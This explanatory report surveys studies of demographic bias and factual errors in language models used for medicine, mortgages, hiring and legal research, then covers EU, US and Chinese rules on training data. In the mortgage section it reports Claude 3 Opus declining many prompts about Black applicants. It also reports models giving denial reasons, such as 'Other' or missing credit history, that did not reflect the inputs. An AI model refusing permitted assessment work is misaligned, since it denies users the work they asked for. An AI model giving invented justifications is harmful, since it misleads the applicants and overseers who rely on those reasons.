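These models had at most 179 million parameters, far too few for clinical work. One continued a case of chest pain by giving the patient "a prescription for a heart-lung transplant". The researchers suspect that larger models might be less sensitive to ethnicity. The statistical tests also measure variation between cases, not between training runs, so training the same model again could change some of the scores. Still, these results are better evidence about training data than any test of a commercial chatbot.

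Adapting a finished general model to medicine doesn't seem to remove stereotypes either. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, gave nine open models 958 social histories from a French hospital, with all signs of gender removed, and asked them to guess each patient's gender on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant "uncertain". Three medically adapted models gave guesses slightly further from the midpoint than general models of the same families. Two of the three were based on an earlier version of Llama than the general model used for comparison, so medical training may not be the only reason for the difference.

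### Changing a patient's gender inside a model

Researchers can also study bias by looking for it in a model's internal activations, as Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did with the chat version of OLMo 7B in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. When asked to describe patients with sarcoidosis, the model made 98% of them women, whereas women make up about 64% of American patients with the disease.

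The researchers used a method called activation patching. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and saved its activations for the word "Male" at one layer. Then they asked for a patient with sarcoidosis and replaced the activations for the disease's name with the saved ones. To find the layer that mattered most, they calculated

rewrite score = (*p*′ − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of "Male" before the change and *p*′ is the probability after it. If the change raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 ÷ 0.98 = 0.5. Layer 18 had the strongest effect. When the researchers doubled the strength of the activations inserted there, every patient became a man and the descriptions otherwise changed little. Inserting activations from the word "prostate" also worked, and even changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses.

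Race was harder to change because information about it was spread over more layers. The researchers could increase the share of patients from another group but could not switch race as reliably.

They also tested whether these representations affect a clinical judgement. They removed the signs of gender from 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Inserting "female" instead of "male" activations raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.5 percentage points on average, and inserting "Black" instead of "White" activations raised it by 8.25 points. Some of this may reflect real differences in how often doctors diagnose depression, but the summaries were otherwise identical, so the model's answers depended on group membership.

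The experiment shows where OLMo holds information about gender, but not where it learned to associate sarcoidosis with women. The association may come from the corpus or from later training, which Thaler and colleagues found made the same family of models over-represent women in most occupations. Patching also can't serve as a fix as it stands, because it replaced a group that was 98% female with one that was entirely male, when an accurate group would have been about a third male.

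### How wording and format change the answer

A model's response to a medical claim can also depend on the format in which the claim appears. In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that the 20 models they tested accepted false claims more readily in clinical formats than in social-media posts. A chatbot might therefore reject advice to put a baby to sleep on its stomach when the advice comes from a forum but repeat it when it comes from a hospital document. Errors in patient records would then be especially risky, since a hospital's chatbot is likely to work from those records.

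The finding fits the idea that models infer a writer's reliability from style, which may also explain why chatbots treated the preprints about bixonimania as reliable. But a test of finished models can't show whether they learned to do this from web text or from later training.

Leading questions can also produce biased answers. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), Akhras, Antaki and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 questions, such as whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate more pain. Three palliative care doctors rated the answers and reported bias in 33% of their ratings, most often because the model had not challenged the question's premise.

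The doctors often disagreed. In a second test, they compared answers about pairs of patients who differed only in ethnicity, age or diagnosis. At least one doctor saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority saw it in only 15%. The reported rate of bias can therefore depend heavily on how researchers combine the ratings.

Newer models gave accurate answers to ordinary health questions but did not serve all users equally well. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk questions in English and Chinese and varied the wording to create 4,320 prompts. Some versions used correct medical terms, and others asked the same thing in less technical, less organised language. They tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

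Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers and gave every one the best score for accuracy. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.6%, by the Wilson formula used for corpus audits. But the answers left out more key facts and gave fewer concrete next steps when a question suggested that the user knew little about medicine. A parent who asks about infant sleep in everyday words might get correct advice but not learn when to call a doctor.

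An automatic judge scored completeness and gave exactly the same score as humans about 83% of the time. Prompting the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone reduced the loss of information by only about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. Xu and colleagues tested only the models' output, so the cause is uncertain. The models may have learned from the web that simple questions get simple answers, or from human feedback that users like short answers.

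### Small differences in newer diagnostic tests

Recent tests of diagnosis have found much smaller demographic differences than the studies of imaginary patients. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared accuracy for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white patients. In the text-only tests, GPT-5 showed no significant differences by race, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed three, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed one.

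Even these four may be due to chance. The text tests included 108 racial comparisons, and if race had no effect, about five would be expected to fall below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The differences were also modest. With one way of prompting, Claude's odds of a correct diagnosis were 9% lower for Hispanic men than for white men. If accuracy for white men were 80%, accuracy for Hispanic men would be about 78%.

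*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports a similar result from 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that a patient was female made its prognosis slightly more favourable, by 0.043 on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex. With so many assessments, a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter to any one patient.

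These results don't mean that the models are ready to diagnose patients on their own. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which leading models named the final diagnosis with high accuracy but were worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider first. A test that scores only the final diagnosis would miss any bias in that list. Such a test also can't show why newer models do better. Developers may have changed the corpus or the later training, or the models may have become better at using the details of a case.

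### What a hospital can test

A hospital can run many of these tests itself, because most need only a model's answers. Its own unpublished cases have an advantage over published questions because they are unlikely to be in any training corpus. A new model may have trained on Omiye and colleagues' nine questions, which have been online since 2023.

Suppose a hospital writes two versions of each of 500 past cases, differing only in the patient's race, and gives them to a chatbot. In 470 pairs, the chatbot gives the same advice for both patients. In the other 30, it recommends a scan for only one of them, the white patient in 21 pairs and the Black patient in 9. If race made no difference, either patient would be equally likely to be the one recommended a scan. A split at least this uneven would then occur only about 4% of the time, so the hospital would have good reason to investigate.

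Doctors who read the advice one patient at a time would probably notice no problem, because each recommendation could be reasonable by itself. Emily Alsentzer, who worked on the GPT-4 study with Zack, makes this point in Medical Xpress' *Study assesses GPT-4's potential to perpetuate racial, gender biases* (2023). Having a clinician check every answer can catch an obviously wrong dose, but it is a weak safeguard against a pattern across hundreds of patients.

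The hospital also needs to ask each test question repeatedly. If a chatbot gives a race-based answer 10% of the time, five attempts have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing it. Thirty attempts reduce that chance to 4%. The hospital should test the finished product, with its usual prompts and retrieved documents, and test it again whenever the supplier changes the model.

Deleting race from patient records does not reliably prevent bias. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) argue in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that removing race from a model is insufficient because historically biased data has a lasting influence. Ahsan and colleagues also cite research showing that models can predict a patient's race from clinical notes that don't mention it.

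A chatbot that passes a bias test may still have biases that nobody thought to test for. A hospital that only compares the chatbot's answers for Black and white patients won't discover that it gives poorer answers to people who write in simple language. The hospital also can't tell whether the supplier removed a false belief from the model or only trained it to answer the best-known questions about that belief correctly.

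A hospital can work around some failures without knowing their cause. If a chatbot still applies the old adjustment when estimating kidney function, the hospital can have ordinary software calculate the estimate with the 2021 equation and give the chatbot the result. This doesn't work for judgements such as whether a patient's pain justifies an opioid, because there is no agreed formula for them.

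## Effects in lending, hiring and legal work

For more than twenty years, economists have sent employers invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counted the replies. A hospital borrows this method when it changes only the patient's race in a case. Researchers now give language models thousands of pairs of cases that differ in one detail, mostly to test them on lending and hiring. Legal questions more often have a right answer, so the main legal tests count wrong answers instead.

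### Mortgage applications that differ only in race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black or white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. To separate the effect of race from that of the credit score, they fitted

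recommendation = β₁ × credit score + β₂ × Black + a constant for each loan + error

"Black" is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. The constant absorbs everything that stays the same across the six versions, such as income and property value. For approvals, β₂ was −0.085, so the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than identical white ones. β₁ was 0.043 for every 61 points of credit score, so being Black had the same effect as lowering a white applicant's score by

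0.085 ÷ 0.043 × 61 ≈ 120 points

The model also recommended interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The gap was wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, it was 0.47 points, or about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years on an average loan.

A lender would not normally state an applicant's race in a prompt, but a model may infer it from a name or an address. In further tests, the researchers replaced the stated race with a typically Black or white name, or with the city in each state that had the highest or lowest share of Black residents. They also repeated the original test with an instruction to "use no bias":

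| What the prompt contained | Approval gap (points) | Interest-rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.06 |
| Stated race and "use no bias" | about 0 | 0.14 |

The gaps for names and cities are much smaller, and a name or city can also suggest things other than race, such as wealth.

Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from April 2024, made by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more across the models, partly because Meta's two models approved almost everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. When it didn't answer, it often responded that race should not be a factor.

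Human lenders seem to show smaller gaps. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, applicants' risk factors explain most of the racial difference in denials. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and risks missing from the data explain at least some of it.

There is also some evidence that the model's higher rates did not reflect real risk. In slides on the same study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) describe a sample of 1,000 loans with known credit scores and repayment records. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates showed no significant racial gap after adjustment for credit risk. When the prompt included race, Black borrowers' rates were 0.43 percentage points higher. Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments about equally often, but this comparison is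 imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from a delinquency rate 7 percentage points lower among Black borrowers to one 9 points higher.

### Neighbourhoods, denial reasons and foreign names

Telling a model to avoid bias does not always work. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each by replacing two lines, the neighbourhood's minority share and its relative income, with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two income figures had to be within 10% of each other, so income can explain little of the difference in results between the versions.

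Three of the four small open models denied the original version significantly more often than the altered one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 12.0 points, and the largest was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where the model denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. Telling the model to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut the average gap to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to be fair and obey the lending law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

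These prompts gave no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They also used a chat format that the models had not been trained on, which could have made the instructions less effective.

The fourth model, from the French company Mistral, would have passed an audit of approval rates because its denial rates were almost the same for both versions. However, it gave different reasons for its denials. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason like that. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited applicants' credit history as a reason for denial more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

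Equal approval rates can also hide associations inside a model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed in the applicant's name. Its approval rates showed no bias, but the difference between its internal representations of the two groups grew from layer to layer. The researchers could reverse nearly all decisions in certain cases by multiplying this difference by up to 40 and adding it back in the middle layers. Because they amplified the difference so much, the test does not show that a name affects ordinary decisions. But they also made the model consistently biased by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters, so a bank has reason to repeat its bias tests after any fine-tuning.

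Newer models can still treat applicants differently in smaller tasks. *MortarBench* (2026) tested whether models would label a wire transfer in a bank statement as foreign because of the sender's name. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the English, Spanish or French personal names. It flagged 70% of names written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but none of those names when they were written in Latin letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 40% of the English names and 90% to 100% of the others in either script. The sender's name is weak evidence of where the money came from, and a wrong label could lead to extra checks on the applicant.

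These experiments show that race, or a stand-in for it, can change a model's recommendation. The link to web text is inferred, because none of the researchers altered a training corpus. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, describe two possible routes: a model might absorb prejudice expressed in the text, or it might learn a statistical link between race and credit outcomes and use race as a sign of risk. They found evidence for the first but could not cleanly separate the two. The effect on actual loans is also untested, and Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to hand underwriting to an off-the-shelf model.

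### Résumés with the names changed

In a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan added names typical of Black men, Black women, white men and white women to otherwise identical résumés. They had three language models rank the résumés against real job descriptions in nine occupations, which produced about 9 million scores. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, report that the models significantly preferred white names in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%.

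Later studies of chat models often found the opposite. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The models saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table shows how much more often some of them said yes to white names:

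| Model | Released | White minus Black (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

In a comparable experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies, the gap was 1.6 points in favour of white names. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, though two of those results could be due to chance, and four showed no significant gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men and most later models favoured women. The panel had only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation of models. The three models in the 2024 study were designed mainly to match texts in a search rather than to chat, which may be why their bias was in the opposite direction.

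Even some recent models don't show this reversal. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked several mid-sized open models to recommend either a man or an equally qualified woman for each of 332,044 job advertisements. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to a version without one. Some models scored the named candidates lower than the nameless version, while others scored them higher. An employer therefore can't predict the direction of a model's bias from the model's age alone.

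### How later training could reverse a bias

Preference training can make a model more favourable to women or Black people if the answers marked as worse often stereotype them. But the pairs of answers do not show how large the correction should be, so the model can end up favouring these groups over others. *How Far Can Bias Go?* reports such an overcorrection for women in texts that OLMo 7B wrote about occupations. Gao and colleagues suggest the same explanation for hiring but did not test it.

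Comparing a base model with its finished version is a more direct test. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, did this for ten pairs, using candidate profiles that stated race, gender and disability openly. They measured each effect as

log ratio = ln(selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the comparison group)

Across all the finished models tested, the models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the matched pairs, later training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates by 152%.

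Those percentages are large partly because the starting values were small. If an increase of 0.101 in the log ratio for women equals 396%, the starting value was about 0.026, an advantage of 2.6%. The base models also gave little weight to qualifications, and later training increased that weight by 235% to 352%, so part of the change may come from the models getting better at the task. The disability penalty grew by a smaller percentage than the weight of qualifications, so it became larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to the effect of, say, a year of education.

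Later training had less effect when the signals were subtler. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten base models with their finished versions, but used names to suggest race and gender and graduation dates to suggest age. Later training raised callbacks for Black and female candidates by only 1.1 to 1.5 points on average. The change for race came mostly from two models. Gemma 3's penalty for Black candidates fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, and IBM's Granite 4 went from a penalty of 6.5 points to an advantage of 1.0. In these two models, later training largely cancelled a bias already present after pretraining.

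By contrast, eight of the ten finished models treated older candidates less favorably than their base versions did, and the average change was 3.6 points. The models' decisions also became more similar after later training, so more candidates faced rejection by nearly all of them.

Hiring is the field where researchers have come closest to locating the source of a bias. Comparisons of the paired models show that later training can create, cancel or reverse a bias, but researchers can still only infer which data are responsible. Wang and colleagues found that in the safety portion of Olmo 3's later training data, examples arguing for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the disability penalty, but they did not retrain the model on more balanced data to test this. The claim that the base models' biases come from web text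 is also an inference. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face claims, not yet proved, that its screening tools discriminated against real applicants by race, sex and age.

### From a small score gap to the four-fifths rule

Whether a small bias matters legally can depend on how selective the employer is. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

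Suppose that a model scores résumés out of 100 and that 1,000 equally qualified people apply from each of two groups. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but the model's bias gives group A an average of 70 and group B an average of 68. The employer interviews everyone above a cut-off:

| Cut-off | Interviews, group A | Interviews, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
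| 60 | 841 | 788 | 0.94 |
| 70 | 500 | 421 | 0.84 |
| 75 | 309 | 242 | 0.78 |
| 85 | 67 | 45 | 0.67 |

A recruiter would hardly notice a two-point difference in the score of a single résumé. With that difference, the process passes the test if the employer interviews half of group A but fails if it interviews fewer than a third, because a small shift in a bell curve removes a larger fraction of the people above the cut-off when the cut-off is far above the average.

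The ratio produced by a gap in selection rates also depends on the share of candidates selected. The 2.12-point gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo would give a ratio of 0.96 if the model selected half of the white candidates, but 0.79 if it selected a tenth of them.

Wilson and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule to data from the 2024 résumé study, comparing white and Black men among the top 50 candidates chosen by one of the models. The ratio averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8 in 55% of the screenings. With a threshold of two-thirds, 21% would have failed.

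Chance probably accounts for some of these failures. If an employer filled 50 places at random from two large groups of equal size, the lower selection rate would be less than 80% of the higher one about 48% of the time. This would happen less often with smaller applicant pools. Before drawing a conclusion from the ratio, an employer should combine results from many vacancies and check whether the same group keeps having the lower rate.

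### Legal questions with and without retrieval

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested models without retrieval on specific, checkable questions about randomly chosen federal court cases. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) summarises the results. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models often failed to correct a false assumption in a question and could not always identify their own false answers. Most federal cases are obscure, so the error rates for famous cases may be much lower.

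Legal publishers add retrieval so a model can read the relevant documents before it answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three such tools, Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, along with GPT-4, on more than 200 questions. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for that accuracy is about 35% to 49%. The remaining answers may include incomplete ones as well as hallucinations.

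The two studies used different questions, so comparing 58% with 42% does not show how much retrieval helps. Both are also too old to show how accurate today's tools are. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations behind current models, and a publisher can replace the model or the search software in a product without changing its name. A law firm that wants a current error rate has to test the version it would use on questions from its own practice.

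### Overruled law and invented cases

Legal errors have different causes, and cleaner training text would prevent only some of them:

| Error | Example | Could web text explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled law | Stating that the US Constitution protects a right to abortion | Yes |
| Popular misstatement | Claiming that undercover police must identify themselves if asked | Yes |
| Invented case | Citing a plausible name and page number that match no real case | Not by itself |
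| Misused case | Citing a real case for a point it did not decide | Unclear |

Legal text, like medical advice, can be accurate when written and later become outdated. *Roe v. Wade* established a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, and the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, so nearly half a century of articles and judgments that had correctly described this right became outdated on that point. A popular misstatement of the law is an imitative falsehood, which a model can learn because people repeat it.

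A model can invent a legal case even if its training text contains no errors. Case names and page numbers follow familiar patterns, but those patterns don't show which case appears on which page. A model that has seen an obscure ruling once, or never, can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation without having learned a real one. A model can also misuse a case because it misreads a retrieved document, so the error may come from neither the training text nor the search.

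In legal work, the tests show that models and research tools gave wrong answers, but the links between those answers and particular web pages are inferred from the type of error. Researchers could test the explanation for errors about overruled law by checking whether an open model makes more mistakes about overruled cases that its training corpus mostly describes as still good law.

The harm also depends on how a lawyer checks the answer. Searching a court database for each citation will expose an invented case but not an overruled one, which exists and may match the model's description exactly. To catch an overruled case, the lawyer has to look for later decisions that changed the law.

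## What regulators require of training data

When a model gives a wrong or biased answer, the bank, hospital or law firm that used it usually has to deal with the complaint, but the company that trained it has the evidence about the cause. The European Union's AI Act gives both the user and the developer duties, including some about training data. American law mostly regulates the decisions of banks, employers and hospitals, whatever software they use.

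### Article 10 of the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules on data apply to high-risk systems. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, screens job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. An AI tool that a court uses to research the law can also be high-risk, but a law firm's research tool generally isn't.

Article 10 sets criteria for the data used to train, validate and test such a system. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for that purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and places the system is intended for. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must meet these criteria and examine the data for gaps and for biases likely to lead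 to discrimination.

The words "to the best extent possible" matter, because no web-scale corpus is free of errors. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article omits them, but the summary has no legal force.

None of this applies yet. The rules for credit and hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

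The Omnibus also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes checking for bias easier. For example, a bank can't compare approval rates across ethnic groups unless it knows or estimates applicants' ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as sensitive.

### Whether Article 10 covers the pretraining corpus

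Article 10 doesn't mention pretraining or models bought from a supplier, and it can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, a credit system built on a language model depends on everything that model learned from, so the web corpus is part of the system's training data. On the narrow reading, a bank that only writes prompts for a finished model trains nothing, so under paragraph 6 the criteria apply only to the testing data.

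Both readings have awkward results. Under the broad one, a bank would have to vouch for trillions of tokens it has never seen and judge them against the system's "intended purpose", although nobody collected them for credit decisions. Under the narrow one, a bank that fine-tunes a model on 1,000 of its own loans would have more duties than one that relies entirely on what the model learned from the web.

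A provider might argue that its fine-tuning data make up for gaps in the web corpus, since Article 10 allows a combination of data sets to meet its criteria. The provider would need test results to support this, because rebalanced fine-tuning data do not reliably remove a pretrained model's bias.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act places no duty on a company that only supplies the foundation model. Under Article 25, however, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk. A bank that starts using a general chatbot to assess borrowers would therefore take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 10.

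The chatbot's original provider would then have to help. The Omnibus spelled out that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified, perhaps in no more than a sentence in the terms of use, that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

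Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model for it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the agreement is meant to let the provider comply fully with the Act. The agreement could be a bank's best source of information, but not before the end of 2027, because the new dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* cover the whole part of the Act that contains Article 25.

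### What developers of foundation models must disclose

The AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models", and its duties for their developers have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires three kinds of document:

| Document | Who can see it | What it covers about training data |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Type, origin and curation of the data, how the developer selected them, and checks for unsuitable sources and bias |
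| Information for customers | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Type, origin and curation |
| Public summary | Everyone | Size band, main datasets, most-used crawled sites and removal of illegal content |

The details that would help a bank most are the developer's measures to detect unsuitable data sources and methods to detect bias. Annex XI of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, covers these, but the list for customers in the European Commission's *Annex XII* omits them. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements in both annexes unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still have to publish a summary of their training data.

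These duties require developers to describe their data but don't require the data to meet a standard of accuracy, so a developer could comply by honestly describing a poor corpus.

The public summary is designed mainly for copyright holders. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) suggests that the summary may also help companies assess how diverse a model's data are. But the template doesn't require developers to report the proportions of their sources. Its section on removing illegal content leaves out "data selection practices", so developers don't have to explain the quality filters they use to select pages. The summary also doesn't have to cover documents that a model retrieves but isn't trained on.

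The template's most specific requirement is a list of the top 10% of the domains the developer crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. If a crawler collected text from a million domains, the list would have 100,000 names, and a large parenting forum might well be on it. Common Crawl falls under a different heading, where the developer has to give only the dataset's name and a link, so a forum whose pages came through Common Crawl would not have to be listed.

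### What the published summaries contain

The number of summaries has grown quickly. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80.

Many of the answers are vague. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content in GPT-6 Astra's training data "may include" keyword rules and classifiers. The AI Accountability Lab objects to this kind of wording because readers can't tell whether a company took the step for a particular model. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

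Some developers give more informative answers. Anthropic, for example, lists Basque, Breton and Korean among the languages with less text in Claude Opus 5's training data, and says it trained the model on physical texts it had acquired. But it gives no amounts, so a hospital in Brittany still can't tell whether the model was trained on enough Breton to answer patients in that language.

The lab's grades measure disclosure, not the quality of the data. The lab scores each of 242 questions 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights them by importance. Pleias gets top marks for describing its corpora clearly, but a clearly described collection of old books can still contain outdated medical information.

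Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody outside the companies checks the answers they give on the summary form. He also notes that the form records whether a developer used a type of source but not how much of it, so a developer that licensed one small archive ticks the same box as one that trained mostly on licensed text.

California's training-data law has had similar results. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic as general, with few details about particular datasets.

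### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

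The Commission first used these powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Office is also looking into the public summaries, but it can only enforce what the template requires, and the template has no question about whether the text is true.

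### American duties on deployers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The Act has no exception for complicated models. Under its regulations, the reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, and the lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A language model makes this difficult because it can write a plausible reason that had no part in its decision.

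In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risk of using models, including those a bank can't inspect. The agencies told banks to get evidence of how vendors had developed and tested their products. If a vendor withheld details, the bank was to rely more on comparisons with other models and on tests of how the output responds to changed inputs. Supervisors can revise such guidance without a new law, so a bank needs to check the current version and whether it covers generative AI.

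Title VII of the Civil Rights Act makes employers responsible for discriminatory selection even when a vendor built the tool they use. It covers both deliberate discrimination and neutral-looking practices that disproportionately exclude a group without a business need. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement against the second kind, but it didn't change the statute, so applicants can still sue.

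Since May 2025, a federal rule has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule covers how the hospital uses the tool, so the hospital can't meet this duty by pointing to the supplier's training data.

In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of AI-enabled medical devices to describe where their development and test data came from and how well the data represent the intended patients. This is straightforward for a scanner trained on 50,000 labelled images, but much harder for a device built on another company's language model, a problem FDA advisers discussed in November 2024. The maker of such a device can still document its own fine-tuning data and test the finished device on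 patients like those it is intended for. A general chatbot that a hospital uses to draft letters would not normally count as a medical device.

### China's numerical limits

China regulates the corpus directly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. In 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets numerical thresholds for some of these requirements. Developers should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They should also have people check at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% of those items must pass. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

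The Chinese rules show that a regulator can set a measurable limit on illegal and harmful content in a corpus. The sample of 4,000 items is large enough to be useful. If exactly 4% of them fail, the 95% interval for the whole corpus runs from 3.4% to 4.7%. But the definition of illegal and harmful content centres on politically prohibited, violent and obscene material, so a sincere but wrong reply about infant sleep would presumably pass. A limit on ordinary factual errors would need a much slower check.

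### A bank that cannot inspect its model's data

Suppose a European bank uses a commercial language model to read loan applications and recommend decisions, and its supervisor asks for evidence that the training data are sound. The bank has four possible answers:

| Answer | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier documents | The broad origin of the data and how the developer curated them | Whether the text about credit is accurate or fair |
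| Contract terms | What help the supplier owes and who pays for a failure | Whether a failure is likely |
| Tests of the output | How often the system goes wrong on the cases tested | What caused an error, or how untested cases would turn out |
| A smaller model trained on known data | Exactly which records the model learned from | Whether those records are fair |

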